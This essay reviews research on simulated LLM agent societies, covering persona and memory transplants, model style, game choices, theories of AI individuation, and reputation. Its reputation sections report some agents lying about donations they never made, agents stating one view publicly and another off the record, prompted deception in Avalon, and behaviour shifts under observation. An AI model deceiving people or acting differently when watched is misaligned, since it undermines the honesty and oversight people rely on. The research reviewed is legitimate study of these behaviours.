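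Across ten runs, 23 pairs of agents became friends in four or more. Someone who watched only one run could have explained each of these friendships by the two characters involved, but could not have known which would recur. Some pairs would recur by chance, because sociable agents form many pairs in every run. To estimate how many, the researchers reshuffled the partners while keeping each agent's number of partners the same, which gave an average of 12.2 repeated pairs. Sociability alone can therefore account for about half of the 23, and the excess (p < 0.0025) suggests that particular agents suit each other.

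It's less clear why lasting pairs form. Similarity between persona prompts was at best a weak predictor. Pairs whose first two hours of messages expressed similar and unusually strong emotions became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate. But the amount of contact in those hours was a better predictor, and adding emotional tone to it barely improved the prediction.

The recurring pairs did not appear with Llama 4 Scout. In ten worlds, no pair formed four or more times, though about two would be expected from reshuffling. The first Scout world seemed to confirm the effect of early emotional tone, with a rate 1.39 times the usual one, but the average over all ten was 1.04. The tone effect carried over to two other collections of personas and to a single world run on GLM-4.5-Air, but not to a third collection or to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's agents stayed in lasting contact with 39 of their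 49 possible partners, which leaves little room for special friendships.

### Questioning copies of the agents

An interview inside the world would enter the agent's memory and might change what it said later, so at eleven checkpoints the software copied each agent's complete state, including its persona prompt, memory and conversation history. The researchers rebuilt the copies outside the world and gave them 40 tasks, including personality inventories. The tasks yielded 105 measures. The world kept running, and the tests did not affect the original agents.

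They also scored every message on 241 traits, such as extroversion, and 11 emotions, such as pride, using probes that compute these scores from a second model's internal activity as it processes the text. They then checked whether an agent's personality test results at the first checkpoint, when its memory could have contributed little, predicted its average scores across the ten worlds. They predicted the scores for 199 of the 241 traits but only 2 of the 11 emotions. Alisch and colleagues conclude that the persona largely determines an agent's average expression of traits but has almost no effect on its average emotional tone.

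If so, an agent that calls itself outgoing is probably drawing on its prompt, while one that calls itself happy may be drawing on something else. But the researchers measured traits and emotions differently. They read the trait scores from a 32-billion-parameter model and averaged them over each whole message, but read the emotion scores from an 8-billion-parameter model at the last token of each message. If the emotion scores were noisier, fewer of their links to the persona would be detectable.

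### Hybrids of persona and memory

For the transplants, the researchers ran another world with a fifty-first agent whose persona was strongly authoritarian. Its test results fell far outside the range of the others, so movement toward it is easy to see. The researchers gave its memory to twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own persona prompts. They also paired the authoritarian persona prompt with the memory of each of the twenty. The table gives average distances from the center of the ordinary group, on a scale where 1 is the authoritarian agent's most distant result.

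| Persona prompt | Memory | Distance from the ordinary center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues say both hybrids moved about 60% of the way to the donor. But ordinary agents already sit 0.187 from the center, so the movement is better measured from 0.187 to 0.898. On that scale, the memory transplants moved recipients 59% of the way and the persona transplants, which swapped the persona prompt, moved them 53%. The standard deviation across the twenty pairs was 0.043 for memory transplants and 0.075 for persona transplants. Memory transplants moved recipients 0.037 further (90% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.063, p = 0.02), though persona transplants moved them further in five of the pairs.

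An agent can be unusual in many ways, so one far from the center doesn't necessarily resemble the donor. But a two-dimensional plot of the test results places the hybrids between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one, so the interpretation seems sound. The result is harder to generalize, because all twenty pairs share one donor, one world and one model. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that other donors may have personas that dominate their memories, or the reverse. An authoritarian may also write unusually forceful notes.

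### What a borrowed memory brings with it

The memory result doesn't show that experience among other agents forms an agent's personality, because the authoritarian agent wrote its memories while running under the authoritarian persona prompt. Suppose, as an invented example, that nobody answers its first post and it notes, "People here lack discipline, and I must insist on order." If an agent with the persona of a mild-mannered accountant receives this note, it will probably answer a personality test more sternly. That sternness comes from the donor's persona, since the other agents only ignored a post.

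Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that a persona influences both which events an agent records and how it describes them. They still conclude that experience alone is enough to change an agent's measured behavior. The transplant shows only that stored text is enough to do this. It doesn't show whether the text has this effect because of the experience it records or because of the persona of the agent that wrote it.

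To separate them, the researchers could add a condition in which the authoritarian agent runs on empty platforms, with the same number of model calls and chances to write notes, and then give these solitary memories to the same twenty recipients. If the recipients again ended up near 0.60, the donor's partners would have added nothing to the shift. If they stayed near 0.19, the shift would depend on what happened between the agents. A result in between would give a rough estimate of how much the donor's solitary activity and its interactions each contributed.

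The existing archives would allow another test without new simulated worlds. Each of the fifty personas has ten memories, one from each run. If the researchers tested the same persona prompt with each of its ten memories, differences between the results could not come from the persona. They could still come from chance, so the comparison would need ten solitary runs to show how much an agent's memories diverge when it has no contact with other agents.

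The transplant results already hint that the content of a memory matters beyond its author's extreme character. The memory transplants paired the authoritarian memory with varied personas, while the persona transplants paired the authoritarian persona with varied memories. Results were more spread out in the persona transplants, which suggests that twenty ordinary memories differ more in their effects than twenty ordinary persona prompts do. However, those memories also came from agents with twenty different personas.

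### Restarting the world after an exchange

The researchers also tested hybrids in a running world. They restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its end state three times, once unchanged, once with that agent's memory and conversation history given to an ordinary agent, and once with the ordinary agent's given to the authoritarian one. In the unchanged version, the ordinary agent took 49 actions in 24 hours. With the authoritarian agent's history, it took none, and its written reasoning in all 45 of its turns was closer to the authoritarian agent's than to its own. With the ordinary agent's history, the authoritarian agent took four actions, where it had previously taken none.

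Two features of the setup made it more likely that the memory would appear to override the persona completely. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the restart, so behaving like the donor meant doing nothing. The exchange also included both the notes and the conversation history, and a model that reads a long record of an agent waking up and stopping again will tend to continue that record, whatever the persona prompt contains.

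A second exchange used two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. Jacquelynn's account, now running with Leonard's memory and history, sent 1,148 messages to other agents, compared with 53 in the unchanged version. Of the 1,148 messages, 37% went to Leonard's former partners and 10% to Jacquelynn's. Leonard's lasting partner, Mary, sent his account 574 messages in the unchanged version. After the exchange she sent it none, although it wrote to her 272 times, and she began writing to Jacquelynn's account instead.

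Mary can't have known about the exchange. She may have been reacting to style, since Leonard had written public posts and his account now sent private messages, as Jacquelynn used to. Whatever the reason, a relationship moved with the stored text within a day. The list of accounts each agent follows stayed in place, so Leonard's account kept receiving Mary's posts.

The researchers then exchanged only the persona prompts of the same two agents. This changed how active the agents were but not the traits they expressed, even though personas had been found to fix most traits. The likely explanation is that a persona has its greatest effect early on, when an agent has little else to go by, and that the agent's own accumulated text then preserves its character after the prompt changes. Two accounts over 20 hours can only suggest this. If it is correct, finding no change after removing a persona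 prompt late in a run would not show that the persona had stopped influencing the agent.

### How much of an agent's writing comes from its model

All these hybrids ran on the same model as their donors. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) instead ran the same personas on different models. They built a simulated social network with five open-weight models of 20 to 32 billion parameters and rotated the models among the personas across 214 runs. Each persona came from a real account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and consisted of a display name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts.

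They then trained simple classifiers on the words and letter sequences in 145,090 posts and comments. One was 92% accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a text, and 90% accurate on personas excluded from its training data. Another was 32.6% accurate at identifying the persona from among 43, compared with 2.3% by chance.

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because random guessing among five models would be right about 20% of the time. Relative to chance, the persona classifier did better, improving by a factor of 14, compared with less than 5 for the model classifier. To avoid this problem, the researchers also averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona and looked for the most similar other combination. In 92% of cases it was the same model with a different persona, rather than the same persona on another model. Some of the models' frequent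 phrases are easy to recognize. GLM-4 tends to write "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", while Gemma often writes "stop trying".

So a persona does show in what an agent writes, but the style comes from the model. When an agent running on GLM-4 says that a neighbor's idea resonates deeply with who it is, the statement may reveal very little about the agent or the neighbor.

The model also affected how others treated an agent. In runs with four models, an agent's model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, compared with 5.6% for its persona. In runs with two models, the figures were 10.2% and 8.6%. Posts by agents running on gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included it. Once the researchers controlled for the content of the posts, the model explained almost no additional variation, so the other agents were responding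 to what the agent wrote. This makes it harder to attribute an agent's self-description to interaction. An agent might come to call itself popular because its neighbors kept replying, and they might have kept replying because of its model.

By contrast, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) studied thirteen agents on Moltbook for one week and found that an agent's personality file mattered more than its model, particularly for the length of its responses. Both results can be right, because the share of variation that personas or models explain depends on how much the personas and models in a study differ. If one personality file calls for terse answers and another for long ones, the persona will account for most of the variation in length on any competent model.

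When an agent's model is replaced partway through its life, the new model continues from a history it did not write. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.1 on web-shopping tasks when it worked from its own history. It scored 28.7 when it took over the history of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 12.9 alone. Summarizing the history before the handover raised the score only to 37.0. These are task scores, not self-descriptions, but as in the live transplants, the old history made the new model act more like the one it replaced.

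### When a persona overrides the payoffs

Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, studied choices rather than the wording and attention that Roytburg and Ippolito measured. In their game, an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen each pick one of two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. The researchers measured how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium of interest is all four choosing the environmental option in 41 "green" scenarios, and all four choosing the harmful one in 12 "tragedy" scenarios.

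They ran the game with and without persona descriptions, and with the payoff table visible or hidden. With personas, the four models almost never reached the tragedy equilibrium, even with the payoffs visible. The next table gives the share of runs without personas that reached an equilibrium.

| Model | Green, payoffs hidden | Green, payoffs visible | Tragedy, payoffs visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
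| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 52.7% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.1% | 16.6% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% |

Removing the personas and showing the payoffs raised the larger Qwen model's rate in the tragedy scenarios from almost zero to about 90%. Manoranjan and Gaikwad take this as a shift from acting in character to following incentives. The green scenarios make that doubtful, because the payoffs there favored the environmental option. A model that followed them should have stayed at 96.1%, but it fell to 16.6%. Perhaps seeing a table of numbers and being told to act strategically, as the agents without personas were, led the model to treat the game as selfish whatever the numbers were.

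The near-zero rate with personas is also less surprising given that the agents can reach the tragedy equilibrium only if the environmental activist declines to campaign. An activist who stays in character prevents it, even if the other three agents choose whatever earns them the most money. The agents kept their role names even without personas, and the word "activist" may have had the same effect on Llama and Mistral.

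The experiment does show that the effect of a persona depends on the model. Llama behaved much the same in every version, while Qwen changed dramatically. The players chose without seeing one another's choices, so none of these differences came from interaction. Rewording the personas also changed the results, with seven wordings of the same descriptions producing an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario.

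### Stances that nobody assigned

A model's tendencies can also conflict with its persona. *Evolving Collective Cognition in Human–Agent Hybrid Societies* (Zhang, Huang and Wang, 2025) simulates a community of thirty GPT-4o agents in which the government plans a waste incinerator. Ten agents started out as environmental advocates, ten as supporters of economic growth and ten as neutral. A researcher then joined as a new resident and argued for one side, either with facts and reasoning or with emotional appeals.

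Reasoned environmental arguments moved 90% of the neutral agents to the environmental side and made the growth supporters less firm in their views. Reasoned economic arguments had little effect on the advocates or the neutral agents. Zhang and colleagues call the underlying preference an "endogenous stance", one that departs from the assigned identity and reflects biases in the model's training data.

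That explanation is plausible, but the experiment used only one model and one dispute. The environmental arguments may simply have been better, or an incinerator may be easy to argue against. One way to test the explanation would be to run the same community on several models, with a dispute in which the economic case was stronger. Another would be to ask each agent about the incinerator repeatedly without discussion, to see how far its answers drift from its assigned position before anyone tries to persuade it. The stance was also not fixed, since emotional economic appeals changed some agents' attitudes even though those agents trusted the researcher less.

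At the start, the software generates a "long-term self-awareness" for each agent from demographic data such as age and education, and never updates it. An agent could therefore change sides on the incinerator while its stored description of itself stayed the same, and a researcher who looked only at that description would miss the change.

In another simulation by the same team, ten agents with fixed ranks shared a café for 75 time steps. A regular customer briefly became the center of a clique, and the owner lost influence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can dissolve their assigned identities and build new social structures. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which rests on the observations of a researcher who worked in the café and could set off emergencies there. The owner could lose influence and still be the owner, so the shift in influence doesn't show that any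 agent's self-description changed.

### Model, persona or running agent

After the exchange, Jacquelynn's account had her persona prompt, Leonard's memories and the same model as everyone else. If it had written "I have always enjoyed talking to Mary", whose self-description would that have been? *Where is the Mind?* discusses the general question of which processes in a language model belong to the same mind, if there are any minds there at all. Philosophers call this the question of individuation, and it arises even for someone who regards such minds as a useful fiction.

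The model is a poor candidate because it behaves differently in different conversations. In Alisch and colleagues' world, fifty agents with incompatible biographies ran on one Qwen model. Hardware is no better, since a conversation can move between servers and each server handles many conversations. The paper therefore initially favors the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs through a single conversation.

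Its main argument is that a model carries forward more than the transcript as it writes. For every token it processes, the model stores intermediate results that later tokens draw on. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it had written the line's first word. Another model that took over mid-line would receive the words but not the plan, and might end on "habit". The paper therefore counts a different model as a different mind. On Chalmers's rival view, the same individual continues as long as the conversation does.

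Two further views divide things up by persona, which here means a stable character that corresponds to a region of the model's internal activity, not a persona prompt. Researchers have found directions in that activity, called persona vectors, that change a model's character across unrelated subjects. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can push it along such a direction until it also praises dictators and gives harmful advice. The helpful assistant is a persona in this sense, but Darwin is not, because a model can play Darwin without leaving the assistant's region.

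On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a single conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from one persona to another contains two successive minds. On the model-persona view, all appearances of a persona on a given model belong to one mind, even across separate conversations.

The paper includes a small experiment that changes a self-description directly. The researchers took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the character of a conscious being. Without changing the transcript, they shifted the stored internal results for the model's own past messages slightly toward the assistant character. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always answered that it was a language model. Within a conversation, then, what an agent says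 about itself depends on these stored results as well as on the text it can reread.

Each view has drawbacks. A person whose character changes after a brain injury is usually still the same person, and a new persona likewise has access to everything the old one said, which counts against treating it as a new mind. The model-persona view implies that a single mind can have simultaneous conversations that share no memories and may lead it to believe opposite things. It also requires personas to have real boundaries, for which the evidence is still partial and comes largely from a few unusual characters.

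None of the three fits Leonard very well. The model-persona view would make him and Jacquelynn one mind if both are the helpful assistant in different roles. The virtual-instance view ties him to a conversation, but an agent with saved notes can outlast any conversation. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) separates the persona from the individual history, so two agents can share a persona but have different pasts, and one agent can keep its past when its model changes. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes work that distinguishes six possible boundaries for an AI self, including the weights, the character and the whole system with its scaffold.

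Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that any of this gives an agent a stable identity. In their view, an external memory is only more text for the model to read, and agents that share a model and swap memory stores have no clear boundaries between them. The Leonard exchange supports the point about boundaries, since a few files were enough to move his habits and his friend to another account. But the stored text also made the two agents reliably different, so "only more text" understates its effect.

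An agent's persona prompt, memory and model may each determine different parts of its self-description. Alisch and colleagues could test this by asking the hybrid for its name, its closest friend and its view of honesty, then repeating the interview with another model in place of Qwen. The name would probably depend on the persona prompt and the friend on the memory. The view of honesty might well stay the same until the model changed.

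## Whether agents track and manage their reputation

When Alisch and colleagues swapped the memories of two agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, a third agent, Mary, stopped writing to Leonard's account and began writing to Jacquelynn's. Mary evidently treated the two accounts differently, but Leonard and Jacquelynn need not have known or cared what she thought of them. Researchers often say that agents in such cases have reputations, but "reputation" can refer to four different findings. The earlier example of the farmer agent whose neighbors think it stingy can illustrate them.

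- Its neighbors keep a record of its refusals to share, in their own memories or on a public board.
- The farmer estimates how they regard it.
- The farmer acts to change their view by giving bread away.
- It does so although no prompt has told it that its reputation matters.

An agent can have a reputation without tracking or managing it. Neighbors can keep a record of a farmer that has no memory. A farmer running on a very agreeable model may give bread to everyone, which improves its reputation even though it isn't trying to.

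### What Project Sid's agents knew about their standing

*Project Sid* contains the most direct test of whether an agent estimates others' feelings toward it. Altera put one agent in a room with three characters, Lila, Noah and Ethan, whose messages conveyed changing feelings toward it. Lila was affectionate, then annoyed, then affectionate again. A language model read the agent's summaries of the three characters and scored each from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). Over four repeats, the scores followed the characters' changing feelings when the agent had its social module, but not when Altera removed it.

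Altera concludes that agents can infer how others feel toward them, but the measure is ambiguous. A summary describing Lila as warm and kind would also score high, even if it didn't mention Lila's view of the agent. In a later test with fifty agents, Altera used the same kind of score to measure what the writer of a summary thought of someone else. Asking the agent "How does Lila feel about you?" would have avoided the ambiguity.

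The same problem affects the test in which a chef had limited bread, salmon and chicken to give to four hungry characters with different attitudes toward the chef. Over six repeats, the chef gave more food to the characters it thought valued it. But the caption to Altera's chart describes the scores as the chef's sentiment toward the characters, so the chef may have fed the ones it liked. A chef that wanted to be better liked would have had more to gain by feeding the character that disliked it.

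For the larger test, Altera gave fifty agents different personalities and ran them in a Minecraft world for more than four hours. A language model rated how likable each agent's assigned traits were, and used the same prompt to rate the summaries other agents had written about that agent. The analysis included only agents with at least five observers.

| | Correlation between assigned and perceived likeability | Slope |
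| --- | --- | --- |
| With the social module | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Without it | 0.62 | 0.16 |

The slope measures how much observers' ratings changed with an agent's assigned likeability. If two agents' assigned likeability differed by five points, observers with the module rated them about 1.9 points apart on average, and observers without it rated them 0.8 points apart. Without the module, the correlation fell less than the slope, so observers could still tell likable agents from unlikable ones fairly well, but their opinions were closer to neutral.

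These ratings show how others see an agent, but not whether the agent knows how they see it, because Altera did not compare the ratings with the agent's own estimate of its standing. Feelings between agents were mostly mutual, so an agent could guess well by assuming that others felt about it as it felt about them. Comparing ratings with estimates would therefore be most informative for the pairs Altera found in which one agent liked another that did not like it back.

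### Records of individuals

Agents can use a record of an individual's actions even when it conflicts with what they expect of that individual's group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, split eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and had them divide points for ten rounds. Each agent had a log of who had given how much to whom. In later one-off decisions, agents could keep points or give them to a member of either group.

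In one test, Chen scripted the log to show a stingy member of the agent's own group and a generous member of the other group. Eleven of fifteen OpenAI models favored the generous outsider, while the four smallest favored their own group. Chen also let agents give up one of their ten points to display the group's badge or to publicly disavow a member. Their choices changed depending on whether a member had succeeded or been disgraced. Disavowing a disgraced member could be a way to protect one's own reputation, but it could equally be disapproval, and the experiment had explicitly offered the option.

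In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) let agents build up their own records over repeated games of Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties. The main version has three good players and two evil players, and the evil players know each other. A leader proposes a team for each mission, everyone discusses the proposal and votes, and the members of an approved team secretly choose success or failure. Good players can only choose success. The good side needs three successful missions, but the evil side can still win afterward by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

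All five agents ran on GPT-5.1 and kept their names (Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve) for 50 games, and the software drew new roles for each one. After every game, the software revealed the roles, and each agent wrote an assessment of its own play and an observation about every other player. In the next game, the agent received its last three self-assessments and the accumulated observations about the others.

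The agents used these records. Ellawela found 105 references to earlier games in their discussions. To measure reputation, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the observations from the first 20 games. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Bob 42 and Eve 29. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana, who had the better reputations, took part in approved missions a combined 150 times, 46% more than the 103 times for Bob and Eve. The gap was still 38% when Ellawela excluded the times leaders chose themselves.

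Some players had better reputations than others, which is odd because the agents ran on the same model and drew their roles at random. Luck may explain some of it. The others called Bob straightforward 27 times after games in which he was good, and never after games in which he was evil. A player that happened to be good more often in the first 20 games would therefore collect more praise, although this would not predict its next role. The model may also prefer certain names. Bob was already suggesting a team of Alice and Diana in game 3. If leaders tend to pick Alice because of the name, Alice's place on the teams doesn't depend on reputation. Counting how often leaders picked each name in the games Ellawela ran without memory would help settle this.

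Memory may have helped the good side. In matched sets of games with five to ten players, evil won 40 of 60 games with memory and 48 of 60 without it, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

It is harder to tell whether the players protected their own reputations. The agents were prompted to record observations about every player except themselves, so they kept no regular record of how the others saw them. Evil players did build trust by letting early missions succeed, in 9 of 12 games when the model had medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did this in none of the 6 games in the matched set and in 27 of 76 other five-player games. But their prompt included a reminder to deceive "while appearing trustworthy", and the trust had to last only until the end of the game. A player that cared about its reputation across games might pass up a useful sabotage so that the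 others would trust it next time, but Ellawela reports no test of this. By game 35, Bob and Eve were warning the others against relying on past games, which would make a good reputation less useful.

### Giving when others will hear about it

Ellawela compared the games with and without memory only by how often evil won, so the study can't show whether players behave differently when others will remember what they did. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, compared public and hidden conduct in a repeated donation game. In each round, the software pairs agents and makes one the donor. The donor can keep its resources or give up an amount c so that its partner receives a larger amount b. Each agent then takes the other role with a new partner, and no pair meets twice. A recipient therefore can't repay its donor, but other agents can reward the donor if they hear what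 it did.

The mathematics shows when giving is worthwhile for a selfish agent. Suppose everyone gives only to agents that have never refused, and a payoff one round later is worth γ times as much as the same payoff now, where γ is between 0 and 1. A donor that always gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. Its total payoff is:

(γb − c) + γ²(γb − c) + γ⁴(γb − c) + …

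A donor that always refuses loses nothing but receives nothing later, so its total is 0. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 5, for example, γ must be at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues normally set it to 0.99. If nobody hears about a refusal, however, refusing doesn't reduce what the donor receives later, so it is always the better choice. Refusing is also better if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to give in that round, so nobody has a reason to protect their record in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

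In both versions, the prompt described the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the version with gossip, it also told donors that the recipient would publish a message about their action, "permanently logged and visible to all future agents". In the other version, it said that nobody else would observe the action and that there would be no message. The table shows how often donors gave when the prompt described the game as endless, averaged over five runs.

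| Model | Hidden | Public gossip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

These differences are very large, but gossip changed two things at once. Donors knew that others would hear about them, and they could also read about their recipients. So an agent might give because it wanted a good record or because its partner had one. The first round could help separate these motives, since nobody has a record yet.

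Other results suggest that the models Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models did act for later rewards. They mostly refused to give when the game had a known end, even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving. Cooperation also generally rose as later rounds counted for more (a higher γ), especially among the reasoning models. Cooperative agents wrote in their reflections that giving would build a good reputation and bring help from others. A model that was merely polite when observed would have no reason to respond to the length of the game or the value of later rounds.

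In another version, donors could publish reports about themselves. Strong reasoning models mostly gave and honestly reported doing so. Weaker models sometimes refused and then claimed to have given. This lowered their own payoffs in the long run, but the false reports were still clear attempts to influence how others saw them.

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating an agent's concern for its own record. Their agents played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The prompt showed the opponent's public score and a short history. The researchers told the agent in half of the trials that future opponents would see its choice and that the choice would update its own score, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous.

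Making the choice public raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in three small reasoning models and by 3.9 points in two small instruction-tuned models. With about 500 trials in each condition, chance could explain the smaller difference but probably not the larger one. The agents responded much more to their opponents' reputations than to whether their own choices were public. Cooperation was 53.2 points higher with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones in the reasoning models, and 37.2 points higher in the instruction-tuned models.

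The two studies differ in how much their agents stood to gain from a good record. Zhu and colleagues' agents had further rounds to play. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma read in their prompt that they would face future opponents, but each trial ended after one round.

A third comparison, in *CoopEval* (2026), casts some doubt on the idea that agents guard their records for later gain. Reputation records sustained cooperation much less well than repeated play did. They also worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what one would expect if agents were building a reputation for future rounds. Agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. An agent therefore had little reason to build a good record, because the others didn't reward it.

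### Public and off-the-record answers

Outside these games, agents can protect their standing by changing what they say. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a decision to discuss, such as whether to submit a research manuscript. At each turn, an agent wrote a public statement and an off-the-record one, which the prompt described as confidential. Only the public statement entered the conversation. The prompts set no goal such as reaching agreement or winning the argument.

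In some runs, the researchers added a past event or future prospect to the agents' relationship, so that one agent stood to lose by disagreeing openly or to gain by agreeing. For example, its career might depend on the other's support. The table shows how often this agent took one side in public and the opposite side off the record, for five of the ten models.

| Model | No added context | Past event favors agreement | Future prospect favors agreement |
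| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Across all ten models, the rate rose from about 3% to about 40%. The word "confidential" doesn't explain the rise by hinting that a model should answer differently, because it also appeared in the runs with no added context, where the two answers nearly always agreed. Context that strengthened each agent's original position also had almost no effect. The rise must therefore have come from what agents stood to lose by disagreeing openly.

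In some off-the-record answers, the agents named career risk or an obligation to a sponsor as the reason for their public position. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat these answers as the model's real beliefs. A junior employee who agrees with the boss in public and complains in private is a familiar character, and the models may have been playing that character. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model's preferences, but good evidence about how an agent will act when its prompt puts it in that position.

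Models may respond to being observed in ways unrelated to reputation. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that mentioning an audience made models elaborate more, while mentioning monitoring made their vocabulary more varied. These changes would not obviously improve how others see the models.

### What the prompts had already told the agents

In most of these studies, the agents' prompts included a reason their reputation might matter. The table sorts the studies by what they tested. A dash means the study had no such test.

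| Study | Others keep a record | Agent estimates their view | Agent acts to change it | What the prompt supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Project Sid*, three characters | – | Probably | – | – |
| *Project Sid*, chef | – | Possibly | – | – |
| *Project Sid*, fifty agents | Yes | – | – | – |
| Chen | Yes | – | Possibly, by disavowing a member | The option to disavow |
| Ellawela | Yes | – | Yes, evil players within a game | An instruction to appear trustworthy |
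| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes | Notice of a permanent public log |
| Jung and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes, in reasoning models | Notice that the choice would update a public score |
| *CoopEval* | Yes | – | Unclear | Information about partners' past choices |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | – | – | Yes | A reason why open disagreement would be costly |

None of the studies shows an agent managing its reputation without some help from the prompt, but the prompts differ in how much help they gave. Telling an evil player to appear trustworthy practically dictates the behavior. Zhu and colleagues' main donation prompt described the public log and said that future agents might act on it, but left the donor to work out that giving would benefit it. Their prompt for a second game was more explicit, warning players that a message "may affect how others treat you later".

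To test whether agents learn from experience to manage their reputation, researchers could run a simulated village in which agents remember who shared food and no prompt mentions reputation. In half of the runs, agents would keep their names. In the other half, the software would shuffle the names every night, so that no agent could benefit from its past generosity. If agents gradually became more generous only in the runs with lasting names, they would have learned to manage their reputation from experience. Some agents on the social network Moltbook seem to seek status, but they may have already learned to do so from their prompts and their models' training.

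### The argument that agents cannot ground a reputation

In *Dissociative Identity* (FAccT 2026), Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue that reputation is the wrong tool for governing language-model agents, however well the agents play these games. They focus on agents that handle purchases, contracts or money for strangers on the open internet.

The argument starts from how reputation works among people. When someone acts, others judge the action, and their judgment becomes part of a record under that person's name. The record affects who will deal with the person in future, so people try to avoid a bad one. Onlookers also learn from what happens to those who fail.

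Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for reputation to work. The person must keep the same identity, and past behavior must predict future behavior. The same parties must interact repeatedly and remember what happened, and others must be able to observe it. A loss of standing must hurt, a new identity must be hard to get, and onlookers must learn from the consequences. The human body helps to meet all of these conditions because it persists, can suffer and is hard to replace.

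Language-model agents, in their view, lack this basis for four reasons:

- An agent consists of interchangeable parts. An operator can replace its model, prompt or tools and keep its name, so its ratings may describe an agent that no longer exists.
- Its persona is fluid. A new prompt can change its character, and its character can also drift in ordinary use, so its past conduct is a poor guide to what it will do.
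- Its memory is detachable. Using a model doesn't change its weights (the numbers set in training), and someone can delete or rewrite whatever the agent has stored about a punishment.
- It is easy to copy. An operator can restart a punished agent under a new name, or copy a trusted one and alter the copy.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem of sanctions with a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for misconduct. The agent may then express remorse and promise to do better, but it loses the lesson when the context is reset. They compare rating such an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose different identity states may not share memories. They argue that courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases, and that an agent doesn't even have a single body.

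They therefore recommend controlling agents before they do harm. An agent's identity would be cryptographically tied to its exact configuration, so that changing the model or prompt would reset its reputation. Other software would monitor the agent and stop it if it broke the rules.

### What persistent names and memories can supply

Experimenters can design a simulated village to meet many of the eight conditions, for example by preserving each agent's name, model and memory and preventing anyone from creating extra agents. Hu and colleagues accept that a reputation system for groups of language-model agents has worked when identities persisted, configurations were stable and no one attempted manipulation. Their argument therefore applies much more to open networks than to the Avalon players.

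The claim that agents can't internalize sanctions depends on what a sanction is supposed to do. A sanction can deter an agent without making it suffer, as long as the model is told when it chooses that it could get a bad record. A scaffold can include this warning in every prompt. Zhu and colleagues used this method to move DeepSeek's reasoning model from never giving to always giving, without changing its weights.

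The same result also supports Hu and colleagues. The model gave nothing when nobody would hear about it, so it had not acquired a general inclination to give, and its good conduct depended on the public log. Saved memory might extend a sanction's effect, as long as nobody deletes it. In Cloos and colleagues' island experiment, notes that survived hourly resets affected the agents' later performance, and a note about losing a neighbor's trust could similarly affect later conduct. One could test this by giving an agent with such a note a new name and a clean record. If it still behaved better, the sanction would have had an effect beyond the incentive to protect its name.

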